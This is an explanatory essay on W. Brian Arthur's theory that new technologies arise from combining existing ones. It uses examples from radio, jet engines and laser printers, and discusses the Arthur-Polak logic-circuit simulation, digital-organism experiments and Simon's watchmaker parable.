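# How new technologies arise from combinations of existing ones, and what this implies for AI

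## The idea that technology is built from earlier technology

Inventors make new technologies largely by combining existing ones, and each success gives later inventors one more thing to combine. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave this old observation its best-known form in his 2009 book, *The Nature of Technology*. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines technology broadly, as any means to a human purpose, so a diesel engine, a chemical process and a speech recognition algorithm all qualify. A component is an existing technology used as part of another. The stock of technology is everything available as a possible component at a given time, and recombination means joining components in a way nobody has tried before. Arthur's account also needs phenomena, the natural effects that technologies use, such as the flow of electrons in a vacuum.

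### From the triode to radio broadcasting

Early radio shows the process on a small scale. *The Electronic Age* (2017) recounts that in the first years of the twentieth century, radio was wireless telegraphy, used to send dots and dashes between ships or from ship to shore. A few inventors, including Reginald Fessenden, were experimenting with speech, but only from one point to another. Radio waves spread in all directions, which engineers mostly saw as a nuisance.

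The signals were also very weak when they arrived. The American inventor Lee de Forest, looking for a better way to detect them, added a third electrode to a diode, a vacuum tube with two. In the new tube, called a triode, a small voltage on the extra electrode controls the current between the other two. De Forest hoped the triode would amplify signals, but at first it did not. According to Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his book, several engineers, including de Forest, combined the triode with other existing circuit parts in 1911 and 1912 and got a working amplifier, which turns a weak signal into a stronger copy. A slightly different arrangement of coils, capacitors and resistors gave them an oscillator, a circuit that generates the steady, single-frequency waves that radio engineers badly wanted.

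Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, place the heterodyne mixer next in the chain. This circuit shifts a signal from one frequency to another. The effect behind it is mathematical rather than physical, and Arthur counts it as a usable phenomenon all the same. If a circuit multiplies two waves with frequencies f₁ and f₂, trigonometry gives

cos(2πf₁t) · cos(2πf₂t) = ½ cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t) + ½ cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t).

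The output therefore contains the difference and the sum of the original frequencies. Mixing an incoming signal at 1,000 kilohertz with a local wave at 1,100 kilohertz, for example, produces a signal at 100 kilohertz, the difference between them. An oscillator can supply the local wave. Edwin Armstrong used this method in the superheterodyne receiver, which shifts the station the listener selects to one fixed frequency that the rest of the set can amplify well. Analog Devices' *Part 1*, a history of early radio, dates his French patent filing to December 30, 1918 and his American one to February 8, 1919.

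Broadcasting came out of transmitters and receivers made from circuits like these. On July 2, 1921, the radio executive David Sarnoff and his team broadcast the Dempsey-Carpentier boxing match. Sarnoff wanted one signal to reach many people, so he needed radio waves to spread in all directions, which had previously been a nuisance.

The triode, which De Forest developed while trying to make a better detector, also led to technologies outside radio. A small control voltage makes it work as a switch, whose open and closed states can represent 0 and 1. Engineers wired these switches together into logic circuits, which made early computers possible. Arthur estimates that the whole development, including both radio and computing, took about four decades. *Of Thinkers and Tinkerers*, a paper on the triode's history, lists the triode's functions as switch, relay, rectifier, amplifier, detector and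 modulator, and describes them as only partly formed at first.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Arthur traces the thought that inventions are combinations back to Robert Thurston in 1889 and Joseph Schumpeter in 1911, though in his judgment neither man made a theory of invention out of it. (Schumpeter's German original carries the date 1912, but Kurz (2012), in *Schumpeter's New Combinations*, notes that it came out the year before.)

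Schumpeter, an economist, had businesses in mind more than devices. He wrote in *The Theory of Economic Development* that to produce anything is to combine materials and forces within our reach, and that economic development consists in carrying out "new combinations". He counted five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new organization of an industry, such as the creation of a monopoly. Most of that list has little to do with invention in Arthur's sense, but both men insisted on jumps. Schumpeter kept the term "new combination" for changes that no series of small adjustments could produce. For example, he said that one can add as many mail coaches as one likes without ever getting a railway. He also held that each round of development creates the conditions for the next.

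The American sociologist William Ogburn came much closer to the modern version in 1922. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* summarizes his view as being that inventions are mainly recombinations or modifications of elements a culture already has. Ogburn thought human mental ability was nearly constant over time, so he attributed most of the change in how much people invent to the accumulated base of earlier inventions. His main evidence was how often people working independently invent the same thing at about the same time.

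Ogburn also compared the growth of inventions with compound interest, where a larger principal earns more interest. But he observed that the rise in American patents, from 473 in 1840 to 39,882 in 1920, fit a straight line better than a curve bending upward. He expected growth to come in bursts, because inventions differ enormously in how many others they lead to. Steam power, for example, led to a great many, far more than the turbine engine did.

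In the booklet *Invention and society*, Waldemar Kaempffert (1930) called new technologies "composites of mechanical elements that accumulated as part of the social heritage", a phrase quoted by Arthur and Polak. He and Ogburn belonged to a small group of American writers who rejected the picture of invention as the work of great men of genius. Another member, Abbott Usher, tried to explain how inventors think. He drew on experiments in which chimpanzees, faced with fruit out of reach, suddenly saw that they could use a nearby stick to get it. Usher thought invention depends on a similar act of insight, once circumstances have put everything needed in front of the inventor. Arthur does not think this is wrong, but he finds it frustratingly vague because it gives no way to compare the invention of radar with that of the jet engine.

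The idea was in circulation long before 2009, though Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, a talk given as his book appeared, says that most earlier writing on combination amounted to a paragraph or a few sentences. In some thirteen years of work on the subject, he had run into a difficulty. If every technology is a combination of older ones, the chain should lead back to flint and obsidian, yet no arrangement of flint and obsidian makes a magnetic resonance scanner. Arthur's answer is that new technologies also draw on newly discovered phenomena, which come from outside the existing stock of technologies. Physicists found that they could affect the nuclear spin of certain atoms and use this to make measurements. Engineers turned the effect into a diagnostic technique, which then joined the stock. Using a phenomenon also takes existing equipment. Radio waves bounce off metal objects,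 for example, but using the echo for radar required high-frequency transmitters and receivers.

### The contrast with Darwin

Samuel Butler called for a theory of evolution for machines in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and several later writers have tried to supply one modeled on Darwin's. In this rival account, different designers produce different versions of a device, users keep the better versions, and the small differences add up until the result is something new.

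In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, Arthur accepts that existing technologies such as helicopters and cellphones improve through Darwin's gradual process, but he denies that this process can produce a jet engine. In Darwin's scheme, a new species of finch branches off from an older one through a long series of slightly different birds. No such series connects the piston engine to the turbojet. A piston engine turns a propeller, whereas a turbojet burns fuel in a continuous flow of air and drives the aircraft forward by expelling gas backward. An engineer can refine pistons indefinitely and still have a piston engine. Arthur told a seminar in Stellenbosch that Frank Whittle, the British officer who invented the turbojet, combined familiar compressors, turbines and combustors in a new way (STIAS, *Combinatorial evolution*, 2019).

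Arthur makes the same point about the laser. He says it did not branch off from anything, meaning that it is not a modified version of an older device. This is consistent with his main thesis, because the laser's makers still relied on existing components and methods, many of them from unrelated machines. The laser printer is an easier example. It combined technology from the computer, the laser and the photocopier, and improving the line printers of the day would not have led to it.

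The argument rests partly on a definition. Arthur calls a technology radically new only if it achieves its purpose by a new principle, meaning a new idea of how to use some phenomenon. By that test James Watt's steam engine, with its separate condenser, was an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's engine and not an invention, however much it mattered economically. The historian George Basalla, who argues that technology evolves slowly and continuously, uses steam as evidence. A comparison of his book with Arthur's, *books* (2012), mentions his point that Newcomen's pump already embodied the basic principles some 60 years before Watt. But Arthur agrees about Watt, so the example divides the two men less sharply than it seems to. A better test would be a case in which many small modifications carried engineers from one principle to another. Arthur concedes that people can sometimes argue over whether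 a principle is really new to a purpose, though radar and the jet engine do not look like such cases.

In Arthur's account, variation and selection still matter, but they take over only once a technology exists. Builders tried many versions of the airplane, for example, and the better ones won out, as the Santa Fe Institute reports from a 2013 interview. Variation and selection also explain practices that nobody designed, such as customary forms of trading contract, which spread because people find it useful to do what others already do. Arthur has come to see biology and technology as a little more alike. In 2009 he described combination in living things as present but rare, citing bacteria that share genes and the origin of the complex cell. By 2019 he was saying that the major transitions in biological evolution are mostly combinations, and that there is "a lot of Darwin" in technology.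 The remaining difference is one of proportion, with new kinds of technology arising mostly through combination and new species mostly through gradual change.

### Three claims inside "technology builds itself"

Arthur sums up his view by saying that technology creates itself out of itself. This could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the idea is that every technology has earlier technologies behind it. Penicillin looks like a counterexample because Alexander Fleming found it in a mold, but Arthur replies that it became a treatment only after chemists used existing processes to isolate the active substance, purify it, and produce it in quantity. He admits that which of these processes count as penicillin's parents is partly a matter of taste. If manufacturing methods count as ancestors, the claim is very hard to deny,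 but it does not predict the pace or direction of technical change.

A stronger reading is that growth feeds on itself, so that the more technologies exist, the more are added each year. This does not follow from each technology being built from earlier ones. If inventors assembled exactly one new technology a year from older ones, the stock would grow in a straight line. Yearly additions might rise with the stock because more components can form more combinations. Ten components can form 45 different pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. But most pairs are useless, and somebody has to try a pair to find out whether it works. Ogburn's straight line of patents was an early sign that the number of inventions need not keep up with the number of possible combinations.

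Ogburn leaned toward the strongest reading, that technology's growth directs itself and would go on in the same way whatever people decided. He argued that inventions have a certain inevitability once the base is ready, and the amplifier, which several engineers arrived at almost simultaneously, fits his view. Arthur does not go that far. He thinks that if technologies had appeared in a different order, the ones built from them would have been different too. A footnote to his paper with Polak, a 2004 working paper published in a journal in 2006, says that technology creates itself provided one sets aside the human activities that create new technologies. His book compares technology to a coral reef, which grows out of itself only through the activity of small organisms. Leaving people out is a reasonable simplification for studying how devices descend from one another, but it is not evidence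 that people's choices make no difference. Arthur said in 2019 that technology is "not inevitable, random or automatic". In broadcasting, for example, the circuits did not determine how people would use them, and few people at first shared Sarnoff's idea of sending one signal to a large public.

Whether any of these claims holds for artificial intelligence depends on how engineers build AI systems. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train a network, a computer repeatedly runs it on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Graphics processors, or GPUs, are chips originally designed to draw images, and they suit this arithmetic because they perform thousands of calculations at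 the same time. A large language model is a big neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks.

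## How a technology is put together from parts and natural phenomena

According to *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, he starts from three general principles. Technologies are combinations of components, each component is itself a technology, and every technology uses some phenomenon, usually more than one.

A hydroelectric plant fits the first principle because it combines a reservoir, gates, a large pipe, turbines, generators and transformers. Arthur allows for trivial exceptions such as the rivet, which may have only one part. The second principle follows from his definition of a technology as a means to a purpose. Every component has a job, or the designer would have left it out, so it is also a means to a purpose. The third principle holds because a device that used no effect could not do anything.

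Arthur also uses "principle" more narrowly to mean an idea for using a phenomenon, such as measuring altitude by the fall in air pressure. One principle can work with several phenomena. A clock, for example, counts the beats of something that oscillates at a steady rate, such as a pendulum, a quartz crystal or an ammonia molecule.

### Taking a laser printer apart

Gary Starkweather built a working laser printer at Xerox in the early 1970s. At the top level, the machine's purpose is to print any image a computer can produce. One level down, it has two main parts: a copier drum of the kind Xerox already made, and an optical unit that draws the image on the drum with a laser beam.

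The third level consists of the optical unit's components, including the laser, a lens, a rotating mirror whose many facets sweep the beam across the drum, and a shutter that turns the beam on and off. For the printer to produce a sharp page in a few seconds, the shutter had to be able to switch the beam 50 million times a second. According to Arthur, Starkweather made the shutter from a polarizing filter and a piezoelectric cell, which form the fourth level. The filter works because light waves vibrate in particular directions and some materials let through only light vibrating in one direction. The cell works because certain crystals change shape slightly under a voltage.

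The drum depends more directly on natural phenomena. Its coating holds an electric charge and loses it wherever light falls. Toner particles with the opposite charge stick to the areas that are still charged, and heat then fuses them to the paper.

In his 2007 paper, Arthur estimates that such hierarchies are up to five or six levels deep. In a later interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 138*, he goes as high as nine. The exact number matters little, because it depends on where one draws the line between parts, and parts on different levels often interact. It matters more for his theory that an inventor can run into problems at any level.

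### Why finding a phenomenon takes equipment

Capturing a phenomenon means finding a reliable way to use it. Early humans could capture phenomena directly. For example, flint flakes when struck, and bent wood stores energy. Fire then let them discover that some ores yield metal when heated, so even at this stage one technology led to the discovery of another phenomenon.

Scientific instruments are a more systematic way to uncover phenomena that new technologies can use. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895 while working with an early cathode ray tube. X-rays later became the basis of crystallography, a method for working out how the atoms in a crystal are arranged, which helped reveal the structure of DNA in 1953. In the strategy+business interview *The Evolution of Technology*, Arthur recounts that by the 1970s biologists had turned their understanding of DNA into techniques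 for altering genes.

Arthur concludes that capturing a phenomenon is itself a form of combination, because it always takes existing equipment. That goes further than the evidence. Röntgen needed a cathode-ray tube to discover X-rays, but nobody could have deduced them from a list of the tube's parts. Physics determines which phenomena exist, and equipment affects which of them people can find. Arthur accepts this when he writes that a universe with different phenomena would have given us different technologies.

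Researchers also tend to discover phenomena in related groups. Between about 1800 and 1875, they came to understand induction, the deflection of charges by magnetic fields, electromagnetic radiation and other electrical effects. Generators, motors, telephones and wireless telegraphy followed. Arthur calls a family of related technologies like this a domain.

### From a need or a phenomenon to a working device

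In Arthur's account, inventing something means linking a need with a phenomenon that can meet it, and the process can start from either one. With X-rays, it started from the phenomenon. Within two months of discovering them, Röntgen had circulated an article with a picture of the bones in his wife's hand, which made the medical use obvious. Penicillin took longer. John Tyndall in 1876 and André Gratia in the 1920s had noticed the mold's effect on bacteria before Fleming did in 1928, but Fleming was the one who saw a possible treatment in it and ran systematic experiments. Another 13 years passed before a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had a usable drug.

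The jet engine started from the need for an engine that worked well at high altitude. In the 1920s, aircraft designers realized that planes could fly faster in the thin air there, but piston engines had trouble drawing in enough oxygen and propellers had less air to push against. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each turned this problem into a list of requirements. Whittle wanted a light, efficient engine that made up for the thin air and, if possible, needed no propeller.

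The next stage is the search for a principle. In 1929 Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a ducted fan powered by a piston engine. He borrowed all of these from technologies with other uses, and each had difficulties. He then thought of keeping the jet from the ducted fan but replacing the piston engine with a turbine. He later wrote that the idea seemed so obvious that he wondered why it had taken him so long.

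In the resulting engine, a compressor raises the pressure of the air before the fuel burns. The hot gas spins a turbine on its way out, and the turbine drives the compressor through a shaft.

Whittle's new arrangement needed a much higher compression ratio than he had planned for the ducted fan, beyond what compressors of the day could deliver. In early tests the combustion chambers overheated and warped, soot clogged the tubes that vaporized the fuel, and the gas came out at uneven temperatures. Whittle could solve these problems by extending ordinary engineering. He also depended on machine tools precise enough to make the parts.

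Other projects had to go down more levels. Physicists knew by the late 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy, but a uranium bomb required separating uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. One method was to pass uranium in gaseous form through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Even under ideal conditions, one unit enriched the uranium by a factor of only 1.0043. A hundred units in a row would give a factor of about 1.5, and the engineers needed thousands of units. The gas also corroded the pump seals, so they had to develop Teflon seals. Arthur calls invention recursive because each solution can create a smaller problem of the same kind, until the inventor reaches a problem that existing means can solve.

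In their heads, inventors often combine known actions rather than parts. Ernest Lawrence wanted to accelerate charged particles without using extremely high voltages. He came across a proposal by Rolf Wideröe to send the particles through a row of tubes, giving them a modest push at each gap. Lawrence calculated that the row would be impractically long. But he knew that a magnetic field makes charged particles travel in circles, so he could send them around the same two curved tubes again and again, an idea that became the cyclotron.

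Arthur's evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. The difficulties with soot and seals are documented in engineering history. His claim that the key insight arrives whole, in a quiet moment, relies on inventors' memories, and Whittle published his more than twenty years later. Arthur's main cases all ended in a working device, so they cannot show how often the same process fails. Not every inventor begins with a clear problem, either. *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”*, a paper on problem solving, argues that people can discover a need and its solution together, without formulating the problem first. Arthur excludes combinatorial chemistry and synthetic biology from his account, because researchers in those fields make random combinations and test them afterward.

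### Why technologies grow more complicated

Whittle's prototype jet engine had one moving part, the joined compressor and turbine, according to *Why Do Things Become More Complex?* (Arthur, 1993). Modern jet engines have more than 22,000 parts and are about 30 to 50 times as powerful. Arthur puts the prototype's total number of parts at a few hundred in one place and 70 or 80 in another, but the increase is very large either way.

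Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, describes two ways of getting past a limit. Engineers can replace a part with a better one, such as a combustion chamber made of a stronger material. They can also add an assembly that works around the limit. Arthur calls this second approach structural deepening. For example, turbine blades melt at very high temperatures, so engineers added a system to cool them.

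The added parts then need further parts. To get higher pressure, designers used a series of compressors. The compressors had to work at different speeds and altitudes, so the designers added adjustable vanes to regulate the incoming air and a control system to sense the conditions and move the vanes. The compressed air could now surge backward through the engine, so they added valves to release it, and the valves also needed sensors and controls.

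Arthur found the same pattern in the search for planets around other stars. A planet's gravity makes its star move slightly, and astronomers look for the resulting shift in the star's light. Between 1990 and 2008, they improved their precision from about 50 meters per second to about 1 by passing the starlight through iodine vapor, which gave them a fixed pattern to measure against. The iodine chamber's temperature drifted, so they added a system to stabilize it.

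Structural deepening makes an established technology hard to displace. A new technology is usually crude at first, and it has to compete with a design that has been improved for decades. Engineers often have good reason to extend the old design a little further. Superchargers, for example, forced extra air into piston engines, which helped aircraft fly higher, though not as high as designers wanted.

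Widespread use can also entrench an older technology. Arthur's work on increasing returns describes how each new user makes a product more attractive to the next, so an early lead, perhaps due to chance, can grow until the alternatives disappear. He gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example of this lock-in. A keyboard can become locked in without becoming more complicated, so structural deepening is only one way an older technology can become entrenched.

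Lock-in need not last. In the cycle Arthur describes, each addition to a technology eventually brings less improvement, and a new principle replaces the old one. The jet engine replaced a piston engine that had become extremely complicated, and then grew complicated itself. A technology may also become simpler without a change of principle. *Trimming Evolution Patterns For Complex Systems* (2000), an article on gas turbines, quotes Yuri Salamatov's view that a better material can eventually do the work of separate subsystems. For example, a turbine blade that could withstand the heat by itself would not need a cooling system.

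### Whether recombination can run out

If people stopped capturing new phenomena, they could still find new principles for some time. For example, rockets already used the reaction from expelled gas when Whittle applied it to a different purpose in the jet engine.

Arthur told strategy+business that there would be "absolutely no end" to the evolution of technology, though he did not expect its pace to accelerate to infinity. But he assumed that scientists would keep finding new families of phenomena, so we cannot infer from his forecast what recombination could do alone.

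A computer experiment with digital circuits comes closer to a test. *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (Arthur, 2016) describes how it produced complicated circuits from one simple component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1. One result was a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. It has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. The inputs can form 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different patterns, and for each pattern each output can be 0 or 1. That allows 2 to the power of 9 × 65,536 possible circuit functions, or about 10 to the power of 177,554, which is too many for anyone to try them all.

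All of these circuits, however, only turn 0s and 1s into other 0s and 1s, so no arrangement of logic gates can detect the spin of an atomic nucleus. Most possible combinations would also be useless. With a fixed set of phenomena, inventors might keep producing new combinations indefinitely but gain less and less from them, as engineers do with an aging design. This is a practical concern because patent records show that new building blocks are arriving more slowly. Arthur does not estimate how long the useful combinations of existing building blocks would last.

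## A simulation in which complex circuits evolve from simple ones

Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak could repeat their circuit experiment many times and change the conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the twentieth century without the triode to see whether radar still appears. Arthur explains in *The Nature of Technology* that they chose logic circuits because a computer can work out exactly what two circuits do when wired together, but could not easily determine whether papermaking combined with the Haber process does anything useful.

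### NAND gates, truth tables and adders

A truth table lists a circuit's output for every possible input. The table below shows the outputs of NAND, the starting component in most runs, and of OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

| x | y | x NAND y | x OR y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit, a known result that *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) illustrates with OR. Feeding the same signal to both inputs of a NAND gate reverses it, and reversing two signals before they enter a third gate gives

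x OR y = (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y).

OR therefore takes three gates. *Evolution of Digital Logic Functionality via a Genetic Algorithm* (2009) reports that AND takes two, exclusive-or (XOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ) takes four, and XNOR (which outputs 1 when its inputs are equal) takes five.

Adders matter most in what follows. A full adder handles one column of a binary sum. It takes two digits and the carry from the previous column, and outputs a digit of the sum and a new carry. A row of full adders, each passing its carry to the next, can add numbers of any length.

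### How the program works

Arthur and Polak wrote a list of needs, each expressed as a truth table. The list has 87 entries, counting each size separately, and ranges from reversing one bit to adding two 8-bit numbers.

At each step, the program randomly draws up to 12 components. On average, half come from a group that contains the NAND gate and every circuit that already meets a need exactly. Nearly all the rest come from the other circuits the program has kept. The program then wires the components together two at a time. Each input of the second component has an 80 percent chance of being connected to a random output of the first. Otherwise, it becomes an input of the new combination.

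The program compares each new circuit with the list of needs. It keeps the circuit if it comes closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit with fewer components. This means a partly correct circuit can survive. For example, TECH-712 got only two of the three output digits of a 2-bit adder right. The program kept it and later produced a correct 2-bit adder by adding parts that fixed the third digit.

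The program packages each circuit it keeps as a single part that later steps can use. Packaging also lowers the circuit's cost. A NAND gate costs 1, and a packaged circuit costs the number of its immediate components, however complicated those are inside. Arthur and Polak meant this to reflect how a technology becomes a commodity. The new circuit then replaces the one it improves on, including inside every larger circuit that contained the old one.

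### What evolved, and what did not

Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of machine time, the program produced 4-bit adders, circuits that test whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and versions of AND, OR and XOR with eight inputs. No single run produced all of them, and some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder.

Arthur and Polak then cut the list to 13 needs that lead toward addition: reversal, implication (a simple two-input function), two-input OR and XOR, the full adder, and adders for numbers of one to eight bits. An 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. Arthur's book reports the 8-bit adders without mentioning the shorter list, which makes the program seem more versatile than it was. With a broad list, the program built a more varied library of circuits but took longer to reach difficult goals than with a narrow one.

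When they took the full adder off the short list, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

A circuit with n inputs and m outputs can have any of (2^m)^(2^n) truth tables. That makes 65,536 possible tables for a full adder, which has three inputs and two outputs, about 281 trillion for a 2-bit adder, and over 10^177,554 for an 8-bit adder. Someone who picked truth tables at random 250,000 times would very probably hit the full adder, but would have about a one in a billion chance of hitting the 2-bit adder and practically no chance of hitting the 8-bit adder. The program's real odds are different, because it may test several wirings in one step and random wiring produces some functions more often than others, but correcting for this makes little difference to a number as large as 10^177,554.

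The program overcomes these odds by first building simpler technologies that are useful in their own right. Without these stepping stones, it would not reach the more complex technologies. Potter (2026) explains in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* that this works because a program that combines a few working parts at a time never has to search most of the unpromising branches.

Oddly, in some runs the 2-bit adder arrived before the full adder, because partial attempts at a full adder are also useful parts for a 2-bit adder. So a finished full adder mattered less than the need for one, which caused the program to keep those attempts.

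The order of invention also varied. In some runs, implication appeared before the simpler operation of reversing a bit, and many other circuits then used implication as a part. It lost this early lead as more efficient parts became available. Real technologies often keep such a lead for longer, as the QWERTY keyboard did, but the program can replace a part instantly and without effort, so nothing can get locked in.

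Progress came in bursts. Once the program had OR, for example, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, saw the same pattern when they ran a modified version of the original program with 16 goals. The number of inventions repeatedly rose quickly after a key circuit appeared, then leveled off as its uses ran out. They had not predicted this, so they treat it as open to debate.

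Suyama and Sato also tested whether more inventors would help. They let groups of up to eight simulated agents work separately and pool their circuits after every trial. All 20 runs with eight agents met all the goals, taking between 37,000 and 77,000 trials, while none of the 20 runs with a single agent did so within 100,000. But eight agents did not produce new inventions eight times as fast as one. Suyama and Sato suggest that the simple circuits are a bottleneck, since no agent can build on a part that nobody has found yet.

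### Heavily used parts and avalanches of obsolescence

Most circuits were of little use as parts, but a few went into dozens of others. Arthur and Polak compare these few to the transistor and the laser. Usage roughly followed a power law, in which the number of circuits falls as a fixed power of how often they are used, though the fit was far from perfect.

Because circuits depend on one another, they can also become obsolete together. Suppose circuit A survives only because circuit B contains it. If the program finds a better way to do B's job without A, A drops out of use, and so may parts that only A needed. Carriage making and blacksmithing declined in a similar way when horse transport ended. Schuster (2006), in *Untamable Curiosity, Innovation, Discovery, and Bricolage*, an editorial in the journal that published the simulation, considers this a real difference from biology. Electronics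 dropped the vacuum tube almost completely when the transistor came, but living cells still make their large molecules with the machinery of their last common ancestor.

In the simulation, small avalanches were common and large ones rare, again in rough agreement with a power law. Physicists find the same pattern in sandpiles. As grains fall on a pile, it settles into a state in which the next grain may set off a slide of almost any size. Physicists call this self-organized criticality because the pile reaches that state without anyone adjusting it.

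Arthur and Polak describe their avalanche data as only "suggestive" of such a state. The network never contained many circuits, so the avalanches covered a small range of sizes, over which many other curves look like a power law. In their conclusion, they write of "a strong indication", which is more than the data can support.

Even a power law over a wider range would not show that the system had organized itself into a critical state. Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, in *Towards a physics of evolution*, describe a mathematical model in which collapse spreads in the other direction, from parts to the products made with them. A product disappears once every pair of inputs that could produce it has lost a member. Removing a fairly small share of the elements can then wipe out most of the others, and for some settings the changes in diversity follow a power law. The researchers chose those settings,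 so the system did not have to reach a critical state by itself.

### The same result with digital organisms

Arthur and Polak's main finding had a precedent. *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), reported experiments with small computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but not perform any logic function. Programs that evolved to perform one of nine logic functions ran faster, by a factor of 2 for the easiest and 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, is the same as XNOR and needs at least five NAND operations.

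When all nine functions were rewarded, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced more variants on average, about 21.5 million against 12.2 million. The first program to perform EQU in one closely studied population shows why the simpler functions mattered. It needed 35 of its 60 instructions for EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

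However, no particular stepping stone was essential. Lenski and colleagues tested 36 arrangements, each withdrawing the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, with ten populations per arrangement. EQU still evolved at least once under every arrangement, and in 124 of the 360 populations. This seems to differ from the case of the full adder, where removing one need stopped progress, probably because the short list of 13 needs offered few other routes to a 2-bit adder. Arthur and Polak do not report removing the full adder from the longer list, so their result shows that a stepping stone can be indispensable when there are few alternatives, but not that every complex technology has an indispensable one.

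In three of the 23 populations of digital organisms that evolved EQU, the function depended on an earlier harmful mutation. In the closely studied population, a mutation destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful one, EQU disappeared. Arthur and Polak's program cannot build on a harmful change like this, because it replaces a circuit only with one that works better or uses fewer components.

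Arthur could not use the simulation's need for stepping stones as evidence for combination over gradual modification, because the digital organisms needed them too. Those organisms reproduced asexually and changed through copying errors, so they evolved by the Darwinian process that he considers unable to produce radically new technologies.

### How much the list of needs contributes

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had favored their result by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved when these were not rewarded. This answers the objection if the claim is that complex features depend on simpler, useful ones, but it does not show that useful intermediate steps are common in nature or in technology.

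In the circuit simulation, Arthur and Polak chose the intermediate goals themselves, and the order of these goals helped, since a long adder repeats the pattern of a short one. They also tried random truth tables, which lack this regularity. The program often could not reach these from the usual intermediate goals, and it also did worse when random truth tables replaced the intermediate goals. They give no figures for either test, but they conclude that the method works best where complicated things can be made by repeating simpler ones in a regular pattern. Radio developed partly in this way, with amplifiers and oscillators reused in one device after another, but the simulation does not show how much other technology does.

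Korhonen and Kasmire (2012), in *Adder*, object that the supply of simple logical needs for such a list is limited, and they propose replacing circuits with arithmetic. Their program starts with the number 1 and the operations plus and minus, tries to reach target numbers, and keeps useful results as parts. It might first make 4 as 1+1−1+1+1−1+1+1 and later find the shorter 1+1+1+1. Any number can be a target, so the list is no longer short, but the problem of order remains because a program that has made 9 is always close to 10.

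Because the list of needs is fixed, the simulation also can't test whether growth in technology causes further growth. Once the program has met every need with as few components as possible, it has nothing left to add, whereas in a real economy new technologies create new needs.

The program also had an unusually good way to measure success. The truth table of an 8-bit adder has 65,536 rows and nine output columns, so it contains 589,824 correct answers, and the program could check a candidate circuit against all of them. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) describes invention as a search in which each bit of information halves the remaining possibilities. Early aircraft builders had some of this information, because they knew from physics and from birds that they needed lifting surfaces, propulsion and a means of control. But they had no table of correct answers they could use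 to score a failed machine as two-thirds right, and they spent years building machines that did not work.

Korhonen and Kasmire's most important criticism is that the model leaves little room for purposeful search. The program keeps a part only if it already brings the program closer to a listed need or lowers a cost, but people can make a part because they need it for a larger plan. The engineers who separated uranium developed Teflon seals for their pumps without first needing them for a simpler product. Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. That may be right, since radar drew on decades of work on transmitters and receivers. But a government that wanted radar badly enough could have paid for some of that work directly, an option the program does not have.

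## Why modular parts and standard interfaces speed up recombination

Arthur and Polak's program packaged each circuit it kept as a single part. Engineers do something similar when they divide a product into modules, which are parts that can be designed and replaced separately. An interface is the agreed rule for how a module connects to other parts. For example, a light bulb is a module, and the voltage and screw thread of the socket are its interface.

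### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon compared two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning both men. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

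Suppose each added part carries a 1 percent chance of interruption. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, and the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each has only 10 pieces, so an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

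Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora. His shortcut is a little generous to Hora, because it charges him for about five parts per attempt, the work he loses when the phone rings, although most of his attempts succeed and take all ten. If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of steps needed to add n parts in a row is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (p(1 − p)ⁿ).

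This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, so the ratio is closer to 2,000. The ratio also depends heavily on p. With one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus would take only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Stable subassemblies therefore help most where work often fails, as it does in invention.

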